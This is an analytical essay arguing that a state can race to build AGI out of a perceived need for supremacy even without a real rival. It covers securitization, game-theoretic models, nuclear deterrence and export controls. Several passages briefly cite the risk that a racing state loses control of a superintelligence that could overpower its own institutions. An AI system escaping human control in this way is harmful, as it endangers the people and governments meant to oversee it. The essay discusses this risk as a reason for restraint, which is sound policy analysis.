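# Racing for AGI without a real competitor: how a perceived need for supremacy can produce an arms race

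## What it means to race without a real competitor

A state can start racing to build artificial general intelligence because its leaders believe they must have it first, even when nobody is racing against them. Most of the debate over AI rivalry between the United States and China assumes that both countries are racing, and focuses on who is ahead or whether racing is wise. The history of the atomic bomb gives some reason to question that assumption. Many scientists joined the American bomb project because they feared a German one. But Germany had decided against a full atomic programme by the summer of 1942, and the American work continued even after Germany surrendered.

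It is disputed whether something similar is happening with AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls it "far from clear" that the United States and China are racing, although a story that they are has taken hold in the United States. The paper adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story spreads. To assess that worry, we first need to define racing and say what it would mean to race without a real competitor.

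### Racing and arms races

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) focuses on superintelligence because a race makes sense only if being first matters, and a state might profit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, whether or not it got there first.

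AGI supremacy means having AGI or superintelligence before any rival, and by enough to dominate rivals. The usual reason for seeking it is the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and power large enough to impose one's will on every rival, including nuclear powers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined it as an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. Katzke and Futerman, who write of a decisive military advantage, name two conditions for it. Military capability would have to increase very quickly, since rivals could keep up with a gradual rise, and the new capability would have to undermine nuclear deterrence.

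*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a state as racing if its main aim in frontier AI is to reach AGI faster than others. Such a state avoids anything that might slow its own developers, tries to slow everyone else's, and accepts extra risk or cost for the sake of speed. A race also needs a finish line, so the paper notes that there is no GDP race. A country that wants a general technological edge over its neighbours is not yet racing in this sense. Katzke and Futerman judged that milder aim to be the dominant position in American politics at the end of 2024.

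An arms race differs from racing in that it requires at least two participants. When one state builds up its arms, an adversary has to keep pace to hold its relative position, which gives the first state a reason to build more. A state can race alone, because the definition of racing refers only to that state's aims, not to what others are doing.

### Three ways for a rival to be absent

In the simplest case, a government suspects that a secret rival programme exists when none does. Proving that there is no such programme is difficult, but it may not be hopeless. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would be very hard to hide under current methods, because it would need huge data centres that other states can observe from a distance. If they are right, a long search that finds nothing is good evidence that no project exists. They concede that a project would be easier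 to hide if developers learned to spread training over many small sites or to use far less computing power.

A rival may also be capable of attempting AGI but not be trying to build it. It has the chips, engineers and money, but uses them for something else, such as putting existing AI to work in factories and hospitals. A government that believes it is racing this rival is mistaken about the rival's intentions, though those could change. Someone who favors a long lead can fairly argue that a country able to start next year deserves attention now. That argument supports taking precautions, which a government can do without believing that a race is under way.

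Finally, a rival may be trying to build AGI first but have no real chance of winning, because the front-runner's lead, usually measured in months of progress, is too large to make up. Whether a lead is too large depends partly on how easily a laggard can catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that spies might steal a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. A leader with poor security could then face a serious competitor in a country that would never have built AGI unaided. A laggard with no chance of winning can still be dangerous, because a state that cannot keep pace may turn to a preventive attack, meaning a strike or sabotage to stop the leader before it gains a decisive advantage.

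### From belief to race

How could a state come to race against a rival that is absent in one of these ways? The argument runs in six steps:

1. The state's leaders hold that AGI supremacy is vital to its survival.
2. With so much at stake, they conclude that they cannot safely rule out a rival.
3. They read weak signs of a rival as strong ones.
4. The state races.
5. Other states respond.
6. The race outlives its original reason.

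The first step is an example of what international relations scholars call securitization, in which leaders present an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. The second step follows from the first because, if losing would mean subjugation, even an unlikely rival can be frightening.

In the third step, governments have to interpret satellite pictures, budgets, speeches and gossip, and a frightened government tends to assume the worst. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the mere perception that an adversary is months from an AGI breakthrough can destabilise international order, because states will act on rumours. On this view, the damage can come before any AI system is powerful enough to justify the alarm.

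Either the second or the third step can lead to a race without the other. A government that will not relax until it is nearly certain of having no rival can race even if it reads its intelligence correctly. A government that tolerates a good deal of risk will still race if it misreads its intelligence badly enough. Showing that a race was reasonable therefore requires showing both that the government judged the chance of a rival correctly and that it weighed small chances sensibly.

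The standard account of why races are dangerous comes from Bostrom. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's summary of his chapter on collaboration, describes a "race dynamic" in which several projects are close to success, the first to succeed stands to gain a great deal, and all of them sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Without a real competitor, there are no longer several projects close to success, but the sacrifice can still occur. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a formal study of what competitors know about one another, cites earlier modelling in which an actor that overestimates a rival's capability may invest too much in its own, making disaster more likely than if it knew the truth.

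The fifth step is the security dilemma, in which measures one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and lead it to respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply this to AGI. A state that races may convince an opponent that it must race too or be dominated. It may also convince the opponent, falsely, that mutual restraint is impossible. Racing would then be a self-fulfilling prophecy. The sixth step does not depend on a foreign rival, since a large project acquires its own staff, budgets and defenders.

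According to the argument, each step is a plausible but not inevitable result of the one before. A government may accept the first step but respond with better surveillance or an offer of talks, and foreign governments may watch a state race and do nothing. The argument's strength in any real case depends on its least plausible step.

### Two games

Much of the disagreement about racing comes down to which of two simple games the states are playing. In both, states A and B each choose whether to hold back or race, and the numbers show how good each outcome is for each state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute the first game, a prisoner's dilemma, to the advocates of racing:

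| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

Suppose that B holds back. Then A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. Suppose instead that B races. Then A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in either case, and the same goes for B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Only the order of the numbers matters to this reasoning. (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go on to dispute the order.)

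Katzke and Futerman hold that the second game, a trust dilemma or stag hunt, is the better model:

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 2 |
| **A races** | A 2, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

Now A does best to hold back if B holds back (10 against 2) and to race if B races (1 against 0). The game has two equilibria, one where both states hold back and one where both race, because in either case neither state gains by changing its choice alone. Each state prefers the first and will race only if it expects the other to.

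In both tables, the worst outcome for a state is to hold back alone. A state that races alone and wins is better off than under mutual restraint in the prisoner's dilemma, but worse off in the trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give three reasons why it would be worse off: its race may provoke a war, it may lose control of what it builds, and whoever controls a superintelligence at home may overpower the country's own institutions. Someone who thinks these dangers are small will find the prisoner's dilemma a better model.

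When a state's rival is absent, the explanation for its racing depends heavily on which game it is playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, A races whatever it thinks B is doing, so ambition is enough to explain the race, even if A is not mistaken about B. In a trust dilemma, A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. On the payoffs above, holding back is worth 10*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/9, so A should race only if it is at least about 89% sure that B will.

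That number is reassuring but shouldn't be relied on, because the payoffs are illustrative. If A's payoff from holding back alone is far below 0, a much smaller suspicion will lead A to race, and the belief that supremacy is vital makes holding back alone look much worse.

The advocates' position contains some tension. As Katzke and Futerman present it, the case for racing is defensive: the United States must race to prevent any adversary from gaining a decisive advantage, and does not seek hegemony. But a purely defensive state gains nothing by beating a rival that is not racing. It would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, which is the order of preferences in the trust dilemma. To restore the prisoner's dilemma, an advocate has to argue either that domination is attractive in itself or that the rival will eventually start racing.

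Both tables also assume two players. If no rival project exists, B is only a possibility that A's officials have in mind. They can still use either table to decide when to race.

### The fourth assumption

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that building AGI soon is technically feasible. The second is that an actor that alone controls AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage. The third is that a nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage. The fourth is that some other actor is racing to AGI or is likely to. They note that without the fourth assumption, there is no urgent need to race.

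One would expect a government to check the fourth assumption, that a rival is racing, by looking at what the supposed rival spends, builds and plans. But officials can also reach it without looking. If they accept the first three assumptions and think foreign officials are rational and well informed, they can conclude that foreign officials must accept those assumptions too, see the same need to be first, and therefore be racing.

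This inference is invalid. Foreign officials may doubt that AGI is near, or that it would let anyone dominate a nuclear power. Even if they accept all three assumptions, they will not necessarily race, because in a trust dilemma a state that fully understands the stakes will hold back if it expects others to do the same.

The words "or is likely to" make the assumption even harder to refute with evidence. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on an online forum, observes that advocates of racing commonly claim that China would race whatever the United States did. If that is the claim, showing that China is not racing today does little to refute it. The six steps help explain the claim's appeal. Leaders who think a rival too dangerous to rule out will want to know what it might do later, and the absence of a project today only partly answers that question.

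A government might believe in a rival for bad reasons and still be right. Explaining how leaders could come to believe in a rival without evidence does not show that the rival is absent. That would take evidence about the rival itself. If others respond to the first state's race by racing themselves, the fourth assumption becomes true, and officials who held it without evidence will seem to have been right all along. Only a record of what the rival was doing before it responded could show otherwise.

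### The idea in 2018

In *Beyond MAD?*, an early paper on the subject, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) distinguished military competition over narrow AI, such as autonomous weapons, from a multiparty, adversarial race to build the first AGI. They reported no state programme to build AGI. Breakthroughs were coming from companies, which were already racing one another for commercial reasons. But they inferred that if AGI were achievable, it "stands to reason" that states would want to get it first. They concluded that an AI arms race could most likely be managed but not stopped, and proposed a treaty, a joint international project and a global watchdog.

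This is a sensible enough warning about what might happen, but it relies on the inference that a valuable prize has competitors. Officials who draw the same inference about the present have accepted the fourth assumption without evidence.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race, among them weaker safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real changes, as industrial laboratories competed for scarce researchers and China announced ambitious goals for leadership in AI. The distinction still matters because the narrative can do harm even where there is no race. Ó hÉigeartaigh and several colleagues have since studied where the American narrative came from. Judging by the title of a Transformer article based on that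 work, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, they trace it to Silicon Valley.

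## How AGI supremacy comes to be treated as a matter of survival

Governments want to lead in batteries, aircraft and many other technologies without believing that second place would destroy them. The argument for racing to AGI begins with the belief that AGI is different. International relations scholars have a theory about how that belief gains political force, whether or not it is true.

### Securitization

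Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed the theory of securitization in the 1990s, most fully in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), written with Jaap de Wilde. In their account, calling something a security issue is an act, like making a promise. Someone with the standing to be heard, usually a leader or an official body, names something that must survive, such as the state, and declares that a threat will destroy it unless people act. If the audience accepts this claim, the speaker gains permission for measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy, emergency spending or setting aside rules.

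A claim that something threatens a nation's survival is only what Buzan and Wæver call a securitizing move until an audience accepts it. For example, an essayist makes such a move by warning of national ruin, and a legislature completes the process if it votes emergency money in response. Whose acceptance is needed depends on the measure. A president can drop a regulation with the support of a few officials, but needs Congress for a large new programme.

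The theory applies whether or not the threat is real, since leaders can securitize an invasion that is already under way. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) uses "securitization" more narrowly, for the incentive to overhype advanced technologies. His example is talk of cyber threats, which focuses on catastrophic warfare and neglects everyday espionage. The broader sense is more useful here because people can securitize AGI sincerely, and might be right to.

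Securitization also changes how people weigh costs. A finance ministry can ask whether a longer lead in batteries is worth another billion dollars. Because savings are useless to a state that no longer exists, it is much harder for officials to ask the same about spending they believe the state needs to survive.

### From an essay to the White House

*Situational Awareness*, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, is close to a textbook securitizing move. He wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He contrasted superintelligence with stealth aircraft and hypersonic missiles, where he thought American leadership was highly desirable but not strictly necessary, because a country that falls behind in one or two such technologies can make up for it elsewhere. His proposals included securing the AI laboratories against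 spies. He expected China to make an extraordinary effort "if and when" its leaders recognized the importance of AGI, and he urged Americans to assume that this effort was coming, but he did not claim that China was already racing.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, has the official standing that Aschenbrenner lacked. In November 2024 all 12 commissioners approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), whose first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to and acquire AGI. The commissioners asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also asked for the defense secretary to give AI-related items a "DX" rating, the highest priority in a procurement system that requires suppliers to fill rated orders before others. These are exceptional measures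 in Buzan and Wæver's sense.

It is less clear that the audience accepted them. Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) described a broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China, but people can want that without wanting a Manhattan Project. The commissioners also described China's ambitions in milder terms than their remedy implied. The report's introduction lists AI with chips, aviation, batteries and robotics as sectors that China hopes to dominate, and a country can have that industrial ambition without trying to build AGI first. The Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a journalist's response on the day of publication, called the evidence "threadbare".

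In July 2025, President Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative in a statement at the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security advisor, described winning the AI race as "non-negotiable" in a White House (2025) announcement. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, read the plan as treating AI dominance as foundational to national security.

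But the plan's reasons are more modest than this language. According to its opening lines, quoted in Asia Times, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. A country could survive without those benefits, which are also tied to AI in general rather than AGI. And the plan's three headings, innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy, suggest industrial policy more than an emergency.

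By September 2026, Trump was describing the contest in all-or-nothing terms. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. The next day, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins", as Associated Press reported in *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He also said that winning would help to deal with the technology's risks. At the United Nations General Assembly that month, he applied the slogan to superintelligence, rejected global controls and said the United States was ahead by "a lot", according to Republic World's *'Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence'*. At a White House event reported by the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets in *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026), he said that the race would have only a winner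 and a loser, and doubted that anyone could come second. He named no date or condition that would mark the race's end.

Securitization usually justifies more government action, but Trump used the language of survival to resist a slowdown at home and controls from abroad. Still, he had not removed the issue entirely from ordinary politics. He conceded that some regulation was needed, and by the end of the month the White House had announced an agreement with China on a channel for discussing AI incidents.

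Trump's slogan doesn't explain why the winner of AI wins everything. For an argument, we have to go back to Aschenbrenner.

### How fast is fast enough?

For Katzke and Futerman, a decisive advantage requires a very fast jump in military capability and the defeat of nuclear deterrence. The jump has to be fast because a slow rise would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. If other states can see early on that a project will end in their subjugation, they may threaten or attack it before it succeeds.

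Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and build better systems, which then build better ones. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would then fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He illustrates the military value of a technological lead with the 1991 Gulf War, in which he says the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, 292 people died on the coalition side and between 20,000 and 50,000 on the Iraqi side. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive.

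The comparison multiplies the length of a lead by how many times faster than usual research is running. A century of progress in a decade is 10 times the ordinary speed, so a lead of two or three years is worth 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, roughly the gap in the Gulf War. A two-month lead at the same speed is worth only 20 months. For two months to be worth 20 years, research would have to run at 120 times its ordinary speed.

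Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months might be decisive, because in a rapid intelligence explosion a few months could separate systems that roughly match humans from systems that far surpass them. But this claim is much stronger than the claim that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade, and evidence for the weaker claim does not establish the stronger one.

The weaker claim has serious support. Rendall and colleagues cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, two researchers who think we will likely see a century of technological progress in a decade if developers keep scaling AI without an agreement to slow down. They also suggest that the early stages of an explosion may already be visible, given how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents.

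Even if research speeds up, rearmament may not. Katzke and Futerman draw on *Engines of power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's study of how electricity changed armed forces. Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies affect military power broadly but after long delays, and that these technologies favour countries whose wider industry has absorbed them. If AI spreads like electricity, several states could adopt it at a similar pace and remain roughly equal in military power.

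The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), explains where the delays come from. Even if an AGI has a brilliant design for a drone swarm, someone must still build the factories and make thousands of small decisions about production, and the armed forces must make thousands more before they can fight with the swarm. People and organizations disagree about these decisions and hold information that others lack, and a better design does not remove those obstacles.

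A defender of racing can answer that AGI would do much of this work itself. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build robot factories, and some weapons, such as hacking tools, hardly need factories. Delay alone also does not protect the laggard. If both sides take five years to field a new weapon, the leader still has it first, by the full length of its lead. But those five years give the laggard warning, which it can use to prepare a defence.

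### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Fearon thinks a nuclear-armed laggard could make good use of the warning. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. That is why North Korea, with about 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, is quite secure against invasion. America's enormous advantage in soldiers, tanks and warheads has not changed this, and he sees no reason why an enormous advantage in economic growth would.

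To undo this, AGI would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike must find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at about the same time. Even a small failure rate is a serious problem for the attacker. If a country has 100 nuclear weapons and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, at least one weapon survives about 63% of the time. The attacker's leaders also could not rely on the 99% figure because, as Fearon points out, nobody can rehearse such a strike under real conditions.

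The target can also make the problem harder by deploying decoys, moving launchers at random and cutting its command systems off from outside networks. If AI made the oceans transparent, the nuclear powers could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, an idea that Fearon credits to a colleague. A state facing a nearly perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's territory in advance. American missile defences already appear to have helped prompt Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield would stop.

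Aschenbrenner replies to several of these points. He imagines sensors that track the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage launchers from within, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He adds that superintelligence would find kinds of weapons we cannot yet imagine.

Whether AGI would give a state a decisive advantage over a nuclear rival depends largely on how long the military buildup takes. Thousands of interceptors per missile would require a vast industrial expansion, which Aschenbrenner himself expects to take years. A nuclear rival would notice and have years to hide its weapons. If the advantage arrived within months, the rival would have little time to respond, but the leader would have to disarm it with hacking and a modest number of new weapons. The case for a decisive advantage is strongest if the industrial expansion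 takes only months, but no one has shown that a state could expand that quickly. The Gulf War doesn't show that a leader could disarm a nuclear rival, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

Fearon likens arguments about weapons we cannot imagine to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If we assume AGI could do anything physics allows, such as brainwash a country's generals, then no defence is safe. But racing would also be a poor response, because no country could trust its own government with such a machine. It would be more sensible to stop developing AGI everywhere.

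Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They add that humans guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to put the chance of such disarmament near zero, but it gives little support to racing because, as they go on to say, the real question would then be whether humans remained in control at all. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that a technology able to overpower a superpower's armed forces would endanger the state that built it if it escaped control.

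I think it is fair to call the defeat of deterrence the weakest part of the case for treating supremacy as survival.

Fearon accepts that a state that got AGI first might make smaller gains, such as seizing territory its opponent cares less about or doing well in the opening stages of a war over Taiwan. Countermeasures would also cost money and bring their own dangers, as smuggled bombs would. But he does not think the remaining risk justifies an intensive arms race. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume, cautions that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government convinced that deterrence is about to fail may race, or strike, even if Fearon is right.

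### Leads that leak

A lead is also worth less if rivals can steal it. Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms or the weights of a finished model. A rival that stole an automated AI researcher could start its own intelligence explosion, and might win by being less careful. In a joint report published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

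This weakens the case for racing, because if the leader's advances leak, money spent on going faster partly funds the rival's progress. Aschenbrenner proposes securing the laboratories, which is sensible, but a country can do that without racing. A follower that depends on extraction can stay close behind, but it needs a leader to extract from. The progress the committee describes is therefore weak evidence that the follower could reach AGI first.

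### How large a lead is enough?

A government that decides, despite these objections, that it must stay ahead then has to work out how large a lead it needs. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (16 September 2022), President Biden's adviser said that US export controls had previously followed a "sliding scale" approach, under which the country needed to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" in some technologies. He said that this no longer suited the strategic environment, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

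In this sentence, Sullivan replaced an achievable target with one that no government can reach. He was talking about export controls on certain key technologies and did not mention AGI, though people sometimes read more into his words.

A government that wants a fixed lead can slow down once its rival falls far enough behind. Suppose it wants a 12-month lead and the rival is 6 months behind. It still has 6 months to gain. If the rival slips to 18 months behind, the government has 6 months to spare, and can use them for safety tests or relax its controls. A government that wants the largest possible lead never has time to spare. It has the same reason to extend its lead at 6 months, 18 months or five years. Only cost can stop it, and securitization makes cost harder to raise as an objection.

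In December 2026, Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, described in the newsletter ChinaTalk what people in Washington had said about export controls. They had told Qian that stricter controls would put the United States further ahead, and so make it more comfortable with slowing down. When Qian asked them, "How far ahead is far ahead?", nobody had a clear answer. Qian concluded from the policies that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". Even Amodei, whose proposals for pacing AI development depend on having a lead to give up, wants that lead to be as large as possible.

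Qian thinks the problem is more psychological than technical. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones on general measures of capability, yet people still talk about China catching up. If no lead is ever considered large enough, people can always argue against slowing down by saying they need to get ahead first.

Officials may have a less psychological reason for not saying how large a lead would be enough. The answer depends on how fast research would run in an intelligence explosion and how much of the lead espionage would erase, and officials know neither. But that uncertainty is a reason to set a cautious target and revise it, not to conclude that no lead could ever be enough.

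Defenders of export controls argue more convincingly that a lead may last only as long as the effort to maintain it. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the USCC judged in November 2026 that China still had a significant shortage of computing power, mainly because of American restrictions. That week the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres in other countries. Even if China is already behind, the controls may be what keeps it there, in which case dropping them would give up the lead. This is a good argument for keeping a lead of a given size, but it does not show that the lead must grow or that American developers must go faster.

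### What a long lead could buy

The strongest reason for wanting a long lead is safety. Aschenbrenner thinks developers may need to pause for perhaps six months during an intelligence explosion, or divert much of their computing power to making sure they can control their systems. A country with a two-year lead could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, it would fall four months behind, so he expects it would not pause at all. He has little faith in a treaty because each side would be too tempted to break out of it.

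Anyone who believes that superintelligence is coming and that others will build it carelessly should take this argument seriously. It also provides the upper limit on the lead that was missing above. The lead should cover the time needed for safety work, plus a margin for misjudging the rival. A longer lead adds little to safety, and a government that keeps racing beyond that point must have some other purpose.

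But the lead helps only if whoever holds it is willing to let it shrink. A government that regards every lost month as a threat to survival will find that hard, however far ahead it is.

A long lead may also increase the danger of war. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing to superintelligence risks attack by its adversaries unless they fail to grasp the stakes, do not know about the project, or believe they can win the race themselves. That belief requires a close race. A comfortable lead gives developers time to be careful, but it also removes this reason for rivals not to attack.

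## Why a small chance of a rival can be enough

A government that treats AGI supremacy as a matter of survival still has to decide how likely a rival must be before it races. The answer depends heavily on whether the government accounts for the dangers of racing and the rival's reaction. A simple calculation that leaves out both seems to show that almost any chance of a rival is enough to justify racing.

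### A rule for deciding whether to race

The following rule is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published model. Let *p* be the chance that a rival beats the state to AGI if the state does not race, and *q* the chance if it does. Let *L* be the loss from coming second and *c* the cost of racing. A state that holds back has an expected loss of *pL*. A state that races has an expected loss of *qL* + *c*. Racing is therefore the better choice if

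(*p* − *q*)*L* > *c*

or, dividing by *L*, if *p* − *q* is greater than *c*/*L*. Suppose that *L* is 1,000 and *c* is 5. Racing then pays if it cuts the chance of losing by more than half a percentage point. If *L* is 10,000, a twentieth of a point is enough. The required difference shrinks towards zero as *L* grows.

Suppose officials think there is a 1% chance that a rival project exists. They expect a real rival to win 80% of the time if their own state holds back and 20% of the time if it races. Then *p* is 0.8% and *q* is 0.2%. The difference is 0.6 percentage points, so they race, even though they are 99% sure that they have no competitor. They would have to be about 99.2% sure before holding back, and no intelligence service can reliably distinguish 99% from 99.2%.

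These officials may be right that the chance of a rival is 1%. If so, 99 out of 100 such races would have no real competitor.

The rule depends on the difference between *p* and *q*, not on *p* alone. Both are close to zero if the rival is too far behind to win, and close to one if the rival is certain to win. Racing achieves little in either case, so an advocate of racing has to show both that the rival is frightening and that racing would change the outcome.

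### When racing is itself dangerous

So far, racing is merely expensive. But it may also start a war or lead a state to lose control of what it builds. Let *r* be the extra probability of catastrophe that comes from racing, and *K* the loss if the catastrophe happens. The rule becomes

(*p* − *q*)*L* > *c* + *rK*.

Suppose that a catastrophe would be as bad as defeat, so that *K* equals *L*, and that *r* is 2%. With *L* at 1,000 and *c* at 5, the required difference rises from 0.5 points to 2.5. If *L* and *K* grow together, the cost *c* matters less and less, but the required difference now stays above 2 points instead of approaching zero. The officials who saw a 1% chance of a rival should now hold back, since they would need to see a chance of about 4.2% before racing.

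When defeat and catastrophe both threaten a country's survival, the size of the stakes largely cancels out. The government then has to compare how much racing reduces the chance of defeat with how much it increases the chance of catastrophe. It cannot settle that comparison by describing defeat in more alarming terms.

Katzke and Futerman give an example with the same structure. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence, which it regards as just as bad as losing control of its own. A state concerned only with its survival would go ahead, since 20% is more than 10%. If the chance of a Chinese superintelligence were 5%, the same state would hold back.

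Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that human extinction may also be substantially worse than an adversary's gaining a decisive advantage. If *K* is twice *L*, the required difference never falls below 4 points. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. A tiny *r* will keep anyone who weighs extinction that heavily from racing, by the same reasoning that leads a frightened government to race over a tiny *p*.

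If a state has no real rival, the danger comes from its own race, because nobody else is building AGI carelessly. An advocate of racing may answer that holding back also risks catastrophe, since a rival would build AGI more carelessly. This is a fair point, but it applies only when the rival is real.

Racing can also provoke the rival. Suppose officials see a 5% chance that a foreign state will try to reach AGI first, and that it would again win 80% of the time if they held back and 20% of the time if they raced. Then *p* is 4%. If racing does not affect the foreign state's decision, *q* is 1%, and the difference of 3 points is enough to justify racing. But if racing makes the foreign state three times as likely to try, *q* is 3%, and the difference of 1 point is too small to justify it. If racing made the foreign state four times as likely to try, *q* would equal *p*, and racing would not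 reduce the officials' chance of losing at all.

How strongly governments react is an empirical question. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect restraint to make opponents substantially less likely to race. They take no position on what a state should do if its opponent were certain to race regardless, because they think no real opponent is certain to. Officials who assume this certainty will leave provocation out of their estimate of *q* and so exaggerate what racing can achieve.

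### The one percent doctrine

The best-known argument for acting on a small chance of disaster concerns terrorism. In PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind read from his book of the same name about a White House briefing in November 2001. Intelligence officers told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists shortly before the September 11 attacks. By Suskind's account, Cheney replied that even a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaida get a bomb called for the same response as "a certainty", and that the issue was not "our analysis".

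Treating a small chance as a certainty justifies far more spending than the rule above. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 10, so it is worth spending up to 10 to remove the risk. A government that treats the 1% chance as a certainty will spend up to 1,000, which is a hundred times too much.

A government that follows the doctrine will also lose much of its interest in evidence. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, a London Review of Books review of a book by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Jeremy Waldron observes that officials who follow the doctrine no longer ask whether a threat is real, only whether there is a significant chance that it is. His example is the American suspicion that al-Qaida was hiding messages in the pixels of photographs. Large numbers of soldiers were sent to Grand Central Station at various times in 2003, but the suspicion turned out to have very little basis.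 A government that applied the doctrine to AGI could learn a great deal about a supposed rival's weakness without changing its plans, so long as there was still some chance that the threat was real.

No government could follow the doctrine consistently, because too many disasters have a 1% chance of happening. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), a review of Suskind's book, points out that the Bush administration did not treat every such threat as certain. So something other than probability must determine which unlikely threats get the full response. A rival that already worries officials for other reasons is an obvious candidate for that response.

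The doctrine also ignores the harm the response may do. Waldron's main example is the invasion of Iraq. He says that few people who sincerely thought Iraq might have weapons of mass destruction would have put the chance as low as 1%, and some might have said one in five or one in three. Even at those odds, they had to weigh the harm from the war itself, which by his account killed tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis and left the United States unable to use force on the same grounds elsewhere. Sunstein calls the harms that a precaution causes "substitute risks", and the term *rK* represents them in the rule for racing.

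Sunstein rejects the doctrine for this reason. According to *Worst-Case Scenarios*, another review of his book, in City Journal, a strict reading of the doctrine would seem to require closing America's borders because a cargo ship might carry a nuclear weapon, but closing them could itself cause thousands of deaths by increasing global poverty.

A defender of the doctrine might say that nobody can put a number on the chance of a secret AGI project, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. One response is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule favours racing only if defeat is worse than the worst that a race could bring. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* warns against eliminating the worst case when doing so would impose high risks and costs, sacrifice large benefits or create uncertain risks of its own. Racing to AGI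 could plausibly impose high risks and costs, and create uncertain risks of its own.

Anyone who lets enormous losses or gains outweigh tiny probabilities can also be exploited. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger offers to repay Blaise Pascal many times over if he hands over his wallet. Whenever Pascal doubts the offer, the mugger promises more, until the promised sum outweighs the doubt and Pascal hands over the wallet. Similarly, if officials doubt that a rival exists, someone seeking money for an AGI programme can persuade them by describing a worse defeat rather than by finding better evidence.

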